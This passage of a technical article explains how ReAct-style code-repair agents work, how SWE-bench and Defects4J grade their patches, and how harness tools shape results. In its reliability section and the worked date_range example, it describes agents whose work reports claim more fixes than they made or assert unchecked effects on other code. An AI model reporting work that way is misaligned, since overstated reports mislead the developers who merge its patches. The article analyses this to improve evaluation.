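# ReAct-style tool use in code-repair agents and its effect on their reliability

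## Automated bug fixing and how a fix is graded

A code-repair agent is a language model that fixes software bugs by working in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, then reads the result and decides what to do next. The usual pattern comes from ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. When the agent finishes, it submits its code changes, usually with a short summary of what it did.

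Coding assistants are now widely used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to people reviewing the output before it takes effect, as the assistants are still imperfectly reliable. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers systems released up to April 2026, some of which work across whole code repositories and patch real security vulnerabilities.

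### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a fault in a program's code that makes the program behave differently from what its developers intended. A patch is a set of changes to that code, written as a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Judging whether a patch fixes a bug requires a specification, which is a description of the intended behaviour, but most software has no complete one. Projects do have a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the outcome with the one the developer expected. Because the suite can run without human judgement, repair researchers use it in place of a complete specification.

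*GenProg*, a 2012 article by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues on an early repair system, gives an example of what a test suite has to contain. A small web server uses the length stated in each incoming request without checking it, so an attacker can send a negative number to crash the server or take control of it. One test reproduces this defect by sending such a request and checking that the server is still running afterwards. But a version of the program that discards every request would also pass, so the suite needs another test to check behaviour that the repair must preserve. This test fetches an ordinary page and compares it with the expected copy.

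No test suite fully describes what a program should do. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) points out that a patch can pass every test in a suite and still fail one outside it. Repair researchers therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and *correct* only if it fixes the underlying bug. Establishing correctness takes a further check, usually by a person reading the patch, and that check is also fallible. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), only one analyst judged each patch, because the work was too tedious to do twice.

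### From genetic search to agents

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). GenProg treats repair as a search. It makes variants of the faulty program by deleting, inserting or swapping statements, runs the tests on each variant, and breeds new variants from the ones that score well. It stops when a variant passes every test or the budget runs out. To keep the search manageable, GenProg concentrates its changes on lines that the failing test executes and the passing tests do not. It inserts only code that already exists in the program, on the assumption that a program that gets something wrong in one place probably gets it right in another. That assumption holds in the web server, where a different function already checks the declared length and GenProg copies that check into the faulty code.

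GenProg's developers later reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch produced the right outputs even on the test suite's own inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. The other 18 defects had at least one plausible patch, meaning one that produced the right outputs on those inputs, but only 2 of them had a correct patch. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then reran the failed cases with corrected scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, and GenProg found no patches.

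The mechanism behind those numbers is general, even though the numbers are old and the tool is obsolete. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes a search space in which correct patches are sparse and incorrect patches that pass the tests are more common. A search that stops at the first patch to pass the tests will therefore often stop at an incorrect one.

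Template-based tools search a much smaller space. Experts write templates for recurring fixes, such as adding a check that a variable holds a value before the program uses it, and the tool tries each template where it fits. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, *TBar* (2019) reports plausible fixes for 101 bugs and correct ones for 74 when given each bug's location. The share of plausible fixes that are correct is far higher than GenProg's. However, these tools can repair only the types of bug that somebody has written a template for.

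*Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Xia, Wei and Zhang, 2022) replaced the templates with general language models that had no special training in bug fixing. In one set-up, the prompt contained a one-line instruction, two examples of a faulty function with its repair, and the function to fix. The model then wrote out the whole function again. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, fixed 32 more bugs in Defects4J 1.2 than the best earlier tool.

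A model prompted only once gets no feedback when its patch fails. ChatRepair, the system in *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023), sends the test failure back to the model and requests another attempt, which yields more plausible patches than repeatedly sampling the original prompt. The designers still fix the sequence of patch, test, feedback and next patch. If the cause of the bug is in a file that the prompt leaves out, the model cannot open that file.

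*RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) lets the model choose what to do next. This makes it agentic by Yang and colleagues' definition, which requires that the model, rather than a script written in advance, control what happens next. The agent has 14 tools for reading code, searching it, applying patches and running tests, and it makes about 35 tool calls per bug. It correctly fixed 164 of 835 bugs in Defects4J, only two more than Bouzenia and colleagues list for ChatRepair, which used the same underlying model, GPT-3.5. However, RepairAgent fixed 49 bugs that needed edits to more than one line, compared with 29 for ChatRepair, and 39 of its fixes were for bugs that none of three earlier tools had repaired.

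### Defects4J and SWE-bench

Real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce, so researchers used to rely on faults they planted by hand. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) provided a database of real bugs. The current version holds 854 bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with two versions of the program, one with the bug and one with the developer's fix, and the maintainers have removed unrelated changes from the difference between them. Each bug also has at least one test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

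Grading on Defects4J usually has two stages. A patch is plausible if it passes the test suite, and graders then compare it with the developer's fix to decide whether it is correct. Of RepairAgent's 186 plausible fixes, 116 matched the developer's code exactly, and Bouzenia and colleagues manually judged another 48 to be equivalent. The remaining 22 were wrong, or at least not shown to be correct.

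On this test bed, the tools get help they may not have in practice, which matters when interpreting their scores. Each tool gets a failing test, which a real bug report may not include. By default, RepairAgent also gets the exact files and lines to change, a common convention in the field. With an ordinary fault-finding tool instead, it fixed 16 bugs in a sample of 100, down from 21. *TBar* drops from 74 correct fixes to 43 under the same kind of change. Yang and colleagues add that papers reporting on nominally the same benchmark also differ in the version, underlying model and number of attempts they use, so many published scores cannot be ranked against each other.

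SWE-bench comes closer to a developer's daily work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users there file *issues*, which report bugs or request features, and developers answer with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. Some are feature requests, so a SWE-bench score doesn't measure bug fixing alone.

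### Grading one SWE-bench task

A typical task, going by the medians that Jimenez and colleagues report, has an issue text of 140 words and a repository of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The developer's own fix changed about 15 lines in one function. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood just before that fix. It does not receive the fix, or the tests that the developer wrote to go with it, which is why people call them hidden tests. Once the agent has submitted its patch, a grading script takes over:

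1. The script restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it with the software versions that it needs.
2. It adds the developer's tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch file does not fit, the script tries to repair the file's formatting, and if that fails as well the task scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and reads a pass or a fail for each one from the log.
5. It checks the results against two stored lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both times. Every test on both lists has to pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure.

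There is no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues do name the ways of falling short, which helps in reading failures:

| | All PASS_TO_PASS tests pass | Some PASS_TO_PASS tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No FAIL_TO_PASS test passes | No-op | Regression |

Only tasks graded "resolved" count towards the score. The median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, which check whether the patch broke something, but only one FAIL_TO_PASS test, which checks whether it fixed the issue.

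Nobody reads the patch afterwards. A task counts as resolved if the patch passes tests that the agent could not see. This is stronger evidence than passing visible tests, but it shows only that the patch is plausible and does not prove it correct. Some of the original SWE-bench tests and issue texts were also faulty, and OpenAI worked with the benchmark's makers on a revised set, SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes the revised set as more reliable.

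### Fixing a bug and being right about having fixed it

Results are usually reported as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With one attempt per task, the estimate is the share of tasks resolved. Pass@1 is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. If an agent fixes a certain bug in 80% of its attempts, independently each time, its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%. Pass@k is useful when a developer can recognise a good patch among the k attempts, but an agent that repeatedly runs unattended should be judged by pass^k.

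None of these metrics measures how accurately an agent reports its own results. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 bugs. The first fixes 70 but reports all 100 as fixed. The second fixes 60, reports those and 5 failures as fixed, and reports the rest as unfixed. The first has the higher pass@1, but only 70% of its reported fixes are correct, against 92% for the second. A team that merges every patch reported as a fix would merge 30 bad patches from the first agent and 5 from the second. "Success" can therefore mean two things: how often the agent fixes the bug, or how reliable its reports of a fix are. The GenProg results showed the same gap, with 55 reported fixes and 2 correct ones, although there the people running the tool made the claim.

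From here on, reliability includes both of these and consistency over repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues define it differently, leaving out the success rate and adding robustness to changed conditions and the severity of failures, but their measure of consistency is still useful. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent that fixes the same 50 bugs out of 100 on every run scores 1. An agent with an even chance of fixing each bug has the same pass@1 but scores close to 0 over many runs.

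Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were general assistance and simulated customer service, not code repair, so the results can only suggest a possible problem for code-repair agents. Outcomes were inconsistent for all the models, and agents often failed on repeat runs of tasks they could solve. The researchers also had each agent rate its confidence after finishing. In recent models the average rating had moved closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence gives a user no help in choosing which results to check. For that, its confidence must be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The models' ability to distinguish successes from failures in this way had generally improved on the customer-service tasks. On the general-assistance tasks it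 had not improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it had become worse.

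## The reason-and-act loop, step by step

How often an agent fixes a bug, and how far we can trust its report of the fix, depend on what it does and sees during a run. Most code-repair agents organise a run as Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct*. In that paper, models answered questions using Wikipedia, checked factual claims, played a text game and shopped on a simulated website. None of these tasks involved programming, but the paper's definition is general enough to apply to code.

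### ReAct's definition

An agent works in an environment, which in code repair is the repository and the machine that holds it. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the contents of a file, and takes an action aₜ. Its context is the whole record up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action aₜ in the context cₜ. In a code-repair agent, the language model is the policy.

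Let A be the set of actions that the environment can carry out, such as opening a file or running a test. An agent limited to A has to go straight from the context to the next action, which is hard if the right choice takes several steps of inference. ReAct therefore enlarges the set of actions to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. An action âₜ from L is a *thought*. It has no effect on the environment, so no observation comes back. Its only effect is on the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

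Suppose a model reads a function and then writes that the loop in it stops one day early. This thought doesn't change the file, but it joins the context from which the model chooses its next action, so an edit to the end of the loop becomes more likely. The same would happen if the thought were wrong. The context contains both thoughts and tool results, and the definition of ReAct includes no step for checking a thought before later steps build on it.

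Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts: breaking a goal into a plan, recalling relevant common knowledge, picking out the important part of an observation, tracking progress, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. For question answering, their prompts put a thought before every action. For tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write one.

Because L is unlimited, learning from scratch to choose useful thoughts would be very difficult. Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B, which already had a good command of language, and left its weights unchanged. The prompt contained one to six worked examples written by people, and the model continued the pattern on a new task.

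### The loop as a program

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the *harness*, sends the model its context, carries out the actions it asks for and returns the results. In outline, the harness does this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + bug report
repeat:
    thought, call = model(context)            # generate
    append thought and call to context
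    if call is malformed:                     # parse
        observation = error message
    else if call is "submit":
        stop; return the patch and the work report
    else:
        observation = run(call)               # execute
    append observation to context
    if steps, cost or time have reached a limit:
        stop without a submission
```

The *work report* is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its last message.

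Real harnesses can be almost this short. The core of *mini-swe-agent*, from the team behind SWE-bench, is about 100 lines long, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package site. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. Every step adds to the end of one message history, so the record of the run (its *trajectory*) is identical to the text the model sees.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) built *HAFixAgent* on top of mini-swe-agent and break the process into eleven steps. The first four prepare the prompt. The harness collects the bug report, failing tests and faulty lines, looks up the past change that last touched those lines, formats what it finds and inserts it into the prompt. The other seven steps are the loop:

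1. The model receives the full history of actions and observations.
2. The harness extracts a bash command from the model's output.
3. It runs the command in an isolated container.
4. It collects whatever the command printed, including errors.
5. It reads off any compilation and test results.
6. It checks whether to stop.
7. If not, it appends the observation to the history and queries the model again.

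The growing context strongly affects how many bugs an agent fixes. RepairAgent, the 2024 system from the previous section, rebuilds its prompt at every step and reserves part of it for the information gathered so far. When Bouzenia and colleagues kept new information for only one step, correct fixes on a sample of 100 bugs fell from 21 to 6. The agent asked for the same information again after a few steps and got file and function names wrong.

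In a long run, though, the context can grow too long for the model to take in. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

Parsing fails when a model formats a call incorrectly. Most harnesses return an error message and let the model try again. RepairAgent first tries to correct the call, for instance by matching a misspelt tool name to the closest real one. It also tells the model when a command exactly repeats an earlier one. Yao and colleagues had found that their agents often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

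### How a run ends

A run can end in several ways:

- The model submits. In EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic*, an evaluation modelled on mini-swe-agent, it does so by printing a fixed marker followed by its patch. In Claude Code, any reply without a tool call ends the loop.
- The run reaches its step limit.
- The run reaches its cost limit, usually a sum in dollars for the use of the model.
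- The run reaches its time limit. With the mini-swe-agent settings in *CRJudgeBench* (2026), the harness checks the clock only between steps, so a slow command can overrun.
- The run breaks down, for example because the connection to the model fails or the model produces three malformed calls in a row.

A timeout on a single command does not end the loop. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild whole programs, the harness kills any command that takes more than three minutes and returns an error message. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) also describes a loop that continues after a slow command or a badly formatted reply, with an error added to the conversation.

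The limits vary widely. Yao and colleagues allowed 7 steps for multi-step questions and 5 for fact checking, and only about 1% of the runs with correct answers needed that many. HAFixAgent gets 50 steps, one dollar and one hour per bug. *CrossSWE* (November 2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, allows 300 steps and 10 dollars. The software kit for building on Claude Code sets no limit on steps or cost unless the developer adds one.

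Limits can also change what an agent does before it reaches them. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added to every observation a count of the commands used so far, because agents otherwise tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *ProgramBench* warns the agent when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain.

In most harnesses, the model decides when to submit, and no test has to pass first. RepairAgent is stricter, at least in design, since its exit tool is meant for use once a fix has passed all the tests. Claude Code's software development kit labels a run "success" if the model finished without hitting a limit or an error, whether or not anything checked the patch.

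*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) covers 8,649 runs of mini-swe-agent with three models and a limit of 75 steps. Of these runs, 3,068 failed. The agent submitted an incorrect patch in 2,075 of the failed runs and ran out of steps in 820. The remaining 173 ended with an empty patch, a patch that the graders could not evaluate, or a connection error. About two-thirds of the failures therefore ended with the agent submitting a patch, as a successful run does. Assuming that every successful run also ended in a submission, roughly 27% of the submitted patches were wrong.

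### A small bug from start to finish

The following bug is invented. A user reports that `date_range` leaves out the last day, so the weekly report for 1–7 March 2026 has no entry for 7 March. The function is in `dates.py`:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def date_range(start, end):
    """Return every date from start to end, including both."""
    days = (end - start).days
    return [start + timedelta(days=i) for i in range(days)]
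```

In Python, `range(6)` counts from 0 to 5. There are six days between 1 March and 7 March, so the function returns 1 March to 6 March. A run might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the function and the code that uses it. | `grep -rl date_range .` | `./billing.py` `./dates.py` `./report.py` `./tests/test_dates.py` |
| 2 | The definition is probably in `dates.py`. | `cat dates.py` | The code above |
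| 3 | `range(days)` seems to stop one day early. I'll reproduce the bug before changing anything. | `python -c "from datetime import date; from dates import date_range; print(date_range(date(2026,3,1), date(2026,3,7))[-1])"` | `2026-03-06` |
| 4 | The last date is 6 March, which confirms it. The range needs one more day. | `sed -i 's/range(days)/range(days + 1)/' dates.py` | (nothing) |
| 5 | I'll repeat the check and run the tests for this file. | The command from step 3, then `python -m pytest -q tests/test_dates.py` | `2026-03-07` `3 passed in 0.02s` |
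| 6 | The bug is fixed, so I can submit. | Submit | The run ends |

The empty output at step 4 does not show whether the edit worked, because the editing command `sed` prints nothing whether it changes the file or finds no matching text. The agent has evidence of a change only after step 5, when the same check gives a different date.

The work report has five sentences, and they don't all have the same support:

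| Sentence in the work report | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "`date_range` left out the last day because its range stopped one day early." | Observed: the code at step 2 and the date at step 3 |
| "I changed `range(days)` to `range(days + 1)`." | Observed indirectly: the agent did not reread the file, but the result changed at step 5 |
| "For 1–7 March the last date is now 7 March, and the tests in `tests/test_dates.py` pass." | Observed: step 5 |
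| "The weekly report now includes its final day." | Inferred: `report.py` mentions the function, but the agent never ran the report |
| "Other code that uses the function is unaffected." | No observation |

Step 1 showed that `billing.py` mentions `date_range`, but the agent never opened that file. Suppose the file calculates hotel bills and counts the nights in a stay by counting the dates that `date_range` returns. A guest who arrives on 1 March and leaves on 7 March stays for six nights. Before the fix the hotel charged for six, and now it charges for seven. The last sentence of the work report is then false, although the agent did fix the bug that the user reported. Someone who reads only the work report cannot tell which sentence is false, because all five have the same confident tone.

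### From written examples to trained reasoning

The 2026 survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* still treats ReAct as the standard control loop for agents that work by prompting alone, but the underlying technique has changed in two ways since 2022.

One change is in how the model expresses an action. With the original ReAct prompts, the model copied a layout of labelled thoughts and actions from the examples, and a program extracted the action from the text. RepairAgent's prompt asked for a structured reply with one field for thoughts and another for a command. Most current models have built-in tool calling, in which the harness supplies each tool's name and arguments and the model replies in a format learned in training. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a modern ReAct step as visible planning text, where the model provides it, followed by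 a structured call with a function name and arguments. One reply can also contain several calls. Claude Code can run calls in parallel if they only read files, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time.

Models can perform worse when a harness requires a different tool-call format from the one they were trained on. *MCPVerse* (2025) compared built-in tool calling with a format described only in the prompt, on general tool-use tasks. With few tools available, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3 with the built-in format and 35.6 with the prompted one, while the other five models' scores changed by less than five points. With more tools loaded, all five models compared did worse with the prompted format, by 7 to 47 points. These are older models and the tasks were not code repair, but the problem could affect any harness that requires an unfamiliar format.

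Worked examples have also become less important. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses a general-purpose agent based on mini-swe-agent. The agent's opening instructions are a few lines long and tell the model to "inspect relevant evidence, act, observe the result, and verify" that it has met the requirements.

The other change is in how models learn to reason between calls. Many current models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This training does not automatically make them good at ReAct. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models on difficult mathematics problems and gave them a tool for running Python. Over 400 runs, the models made almost no tool calls and kept reasoning in text.

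Developers therefore train models on whole runs with tools. The training set for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) included 24,667 coding tasks from real GitHub issues, each with an environment where the agent could run code. DeepSeek kept a task's environment only if the project's own fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets out how such training assigns credit. The model attempts a task, and each step t earns a reward rₜ that combines success at the task, speed, and good form, with penalties for malformed tool calls. For bug fixes, hidden tests of the kind that SWE-bench uses determine whether the patch works. If the run has n steps and B is a baseline for comparison, the credit for step t is

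(rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ) − B

Training makes the text the model wrote at a step more likely if that step's credit is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A thought early in the run can receive credit because the tests passed 50 steps later. Yao and colleagues had taken a first step in this direction by training smaller models on 3,000 of their own successful runs.

When a model reasons at length, the harness has to decide how much of the reasoning to keep in the context. DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, discarded its reasoning when the next message arrived. In a tool loop, this forces the model to think through the whole problem again after every call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the reasoning while tool results come in and drops it when the user writes again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps it even after a new user message. MiniMax likewise appends the reasoning, the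 call and the result to the history at every step. It reports that removing past reasoning lowers scores, particularly on software engineering and long searches.

Some evidence suggests that an agent doesn't need to keep all of its past reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested this on office tasks. In one test, deleting all past reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.67, but keeping only the latest passage did as well as keeping everything. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't change the score, though the model then wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning. A code-repair agent also saves much of its progress to disk, as edits to files. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified with its reasoning mode on, and other set-ups, including one with reasoning off, scored between 72% and 74%. So extended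 reasoning may matter less for bug fixing than MiniMax's result suggests, at least on that benchmark.

### How much freedom to give the model

Every agent of this kind lets the model choose its next action, but harnesses differ in how many actions they offer at a given point. RepairAgent uses a finite state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. Each stage offers its own set of tools:

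- In "understand the bug", where every run starts, the agent can look at the failing tests and the location of the fault. It leaves this stage by stating a hypothesis about the cause.
- In "collect information to fix the bug", it can search the repository and read code that might help with a fix.
- In "try to fix the bug", it applies patches, and the harness runs the tests on each one and undoes any patch that fails.
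- "Done" ends the run.

If the agent discards its hypothesis, it returns to the first stage, and it can also ask to collect more information after a failed fix. Bouzenia and colleagues added these stages because earlier versions of the agent often explored aimlessly. On the sample of 100, removing the state machine cut correct fixes from 21 to 14 and raised the cost from 16 to 31 dollars. Without it, the agent often proposed a fix, usually a wrong one, before it had gathered any information.

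Current harnesses mostly let the model choose the order of the work. OpenHands' *Agent* page, which documents an open-source coding agent, describes a step in which the harness queries the model, turns any tool calls into actions, executes them and records the results. The harness can ask a person to confirm a risky action, but it doesn't require the work to pass through set stages. mini-swe-agent also drops the specialised tools. Its developers put a lot of effort into such tools in 2024 and say that much of that is no longer necessary with more capable models. Their page reports a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

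Shi and colleagues ran both designs with the same models, on all 854 bugs in the current Defects4J. Both agents received the exact location of each bug. The table gives the number of plausible patches, with HAFixAgent's information about past changes switched off:

| Model | HAFixAgent (free choice of bash commands) | RepairAgent (state machine and fixed tools) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 522 | 348 |
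| Devstral-Small-2 | 218 | 252 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 129 | 207 |

The strongest model did much better with HAFixAgent's free loop, and the two weaker ones did better with RepairAgent. This fits the view that structure helps weaker models stay on task but restricts stronger ones. However, the agents also differ in how they call tools. RepairAgent uses the models' built-in tool calling, while HAFixAgent extracts commands from free text. Shi and colleagues think this is a likely reason for the weaker models' results, especially for Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose developers optimised it for tool use. Bouzenia and colleagues tested the state machine without changing anything else, but they used only 100 bugs and one model, GPT-3.5.

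## The file, search, edit and shell tools

During a run, a model gets all its information about a repository from the text its tools return. In the `date_range` example, that text came from ordinary shell commands: `grep` to search, `cat` to read, `sed` to edit and `python` to run code. Programmers designed these commands for people, and many harnesses add tools made for models.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *agent-computer interface* in *SWE-agent* for this layer, which covers the commands an agent can use and the form in which results come back. They argue for designing it specifically for models because people can skim past irrelevant text, whereas a model has to process everything in its context, and distracting text can make its output worse.

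### Reading files

SWE-agent's `open` command takes a file path and an optional line number. It returns a window of up to 100 numbered lines, along with the file's length and the number of lines above and below the window. Other commands scroll the window or jump to a given line. `cat`, by contrast, puts the whole file into the context.

A window can hide code that the model needs. If a function continues below the window, a model that edits the visible part has to guess the rest. Other viewers truncate the file at a set length. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) starts from an agent whose viewer stops after 10,000 characters and whose edit command replaces the whole file. If the agent rewrote a long file from that view alone, it would delete everything after the first 10,000 characters.

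### Searching

SWE-agent has separate commands for finding a file by name, searching a folder and searching one file. The folder search lists each matching file and its number of matches, but not the matching lines. If a search has more than 50 results, the tool returns none of them and suggests a more specific query.

If a search returns nothing, the agent needs an extra step, but a shortened list can look complete. In the `date_range` run, the search returned four files, including `billing.py`. If a cap had dropped that file without a warning, the model would have had no sign that billing used the function. Even a complete list contains only literal matches, so `grep` won't find a file that uses `date_range` only through another function.

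### Editing

SWE-agent's `edit` command takes the first and last line numbers of the range to replace, along with the new text, and the viewer then shows the changed code. If an edit adds three lines, everything below it moves down, so a later edit there that uses line numbers from an older view will overwrite the wrong code.

Most current editors use exact string replacement, in which the model supplies the old text and the new text. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) gives the typical rule that the old text must match the file exactly and occur only once, or the tool changes nothing. The model no longer needs line numbers, but one wrong space makes the edit fail and return an error message.

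The model can also rewrite the whole file. This avoids matching problems, but it takes many output tokens for long files, and the model may introduce mistakes into code that should have stayed the same. With all these formats, a success message confirms only that the text changed, not that the program now works.

### Running commands

A shell tool runs a command and returns what it prints. Many shell tools also return an exit code, a number that is zero if the command reported no error. The shell can do everything the file, search and edit tools do, and it can also run the tests.

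*SWE-OPD* (2026) describes a set-up in which every call starts a new shell. Changes to files persist between calls, but changes of directory do not. If an agent enters a folder in one step and runs the tests in the next, the tests will run from the original folder, which can mislead the agent for the rest of the run.

Exit codes can also mislead. If a model runs `pytest | tail -5` to see only the last five lines of the test output, bash by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even if tests failed.

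Many commands print nothing when they succeed. In that case, SWE-agent returns a message that the command ran successfully and produced no output, so the model doesn't have to interpret a blank. Even this message would not have shown whether the `sed` edit in the `date_range` run had worked.

The harness itself can return a false result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness that starts reading a file before the model's reply is complete. If the model provider's filter then refuses the reply, the harness may report the read as "not run" even though it ran. One item on Joshi's checklist requires tool results to be non-empty, limited in length and kept, and Joshi's own harness failed it.

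### What SWE-agent's tools were worth

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. The model solved 2.67% of the tasks when a retrieval program chose the files and the model wrote a patch in one go, 11.0% as an agent with a plain shell, and 18.0% with SWE-agent.

The paper's introduction gives a larger gain over the shell, 10.7 percentage points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. The gain is 7 points when both agents have an example and 9 when neither does.

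The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search tools | 15.7% |
| No linter (automatic code check) on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history of tool results | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
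| No edit command | 10.3% |

Six runs of the complete version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so most of these drops are larger than the variation between runs. The smallest drop, from removing the worked example, is only five tasks.

Without the edit command, the agent did slightly worse than the one with a plain shell, so the viewer and search tools gave no advantage on their own. The model had to edit with `sed` or overwrite whole files, and neither method shows the result of the edit.

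Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search tool. This design imitated the search in a programmer's text editor, where a person presses "next" until something looks right. The model instead tended to go through every match, which could use up its four-dollar budget per task or fill its context.

The results for whole files and full histories also show that more output can make the agent perform worse. Old output costs money, distracts the model and goes out of date. After several edits, the context holds several versions of the same code, and the model may base its next edit on an outdated one. SWE-agent therefore reduces all but the last five tool results to one line each.

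The best amount of output varied by model. On a small development set, doubling the window to 200 lines lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 15.1% to 10.8%, but Claude 3 Opus showed no consistent pattern.

A later experiment suggests that running out of context space was a large part of the problem. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared several ways of shortening the history with leaving it alone, using four models on SWE-bench Verified. Shortening raised the average score by 35.7 points when the context could hold 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but by only 2.7 points when it could hold 128,000. Most of the benefit came from runs that would otherwise have exceeded the context limit and stopped.

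### Rejected edits and recovery

After every edit to a Python file, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes without running it. The linter looks for a short list of errors, including bad syntax, wrong indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduced such an error, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error message, the code as it would have looked and the original code.

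During development, the designers tried leaving out parts of this message. The model might misdiagnose its mistake without the error type, and it repeated the same edit more often when the message didn't show the rejected version.

The check also forces the agent to make some edits in a particular order. To remove a function parameter, for instance, the agent has to remove every use of it first or do everything in one edit. If it starts with the function's header, the remaining uses become undefined names and the linter rejects the change. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the edit and adds the linter's findings to the tool result, which avoids this problem but leaves the broken code in place until the agent repairs it. Neither approach detects faulty logic, so changing `range(days)` to `range(days + 2)` in `date_range` would pass both checks.

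On the full SWE-bench, 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo had at least one rejected edit. An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting one accepted, but after a single rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. On average, agents that recovered did so after 2.2 rejections, while those that moved on to something else did so after 5.6 in a row.

Part of the fall is probably because difficult edits often fail more than once. But a failed edit can also cause the next failure. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues saw models base new edits on the rejected code because it was more recent in the context than the real file. They used GPT-4o to classify 248 failed runs on SWE-bench Lite, and it attributed 23.4% of them to repeated failing edits. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a sample of only 15 runs.

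### Do current models still need special tools?

The SWE-agent team later built mini-swe-agent, which uses only bash. It runs each command as a separate process, which makes it easy to move the work into an isolated container. The developers now recommend it as the default and suggest SWE-agent for people who want to experiment with tools. SWE-bench uses mini-swe-agent for a ranking of language models so that every model has the same minimal harness.

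Its score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified shows that a capable model can do well without special tools. It doesn't show that such tools have stopped helping, because both the models and the tasks differ from those in the 2024 experiment. Fan and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They ran each model in the same harness, once with a full set of file and search tools as well as bash, and once with bash as the only way to work on the code:

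| Model | Full tool set | Bash only | Cost per task, full set / bash only |
|---|---|---|---|
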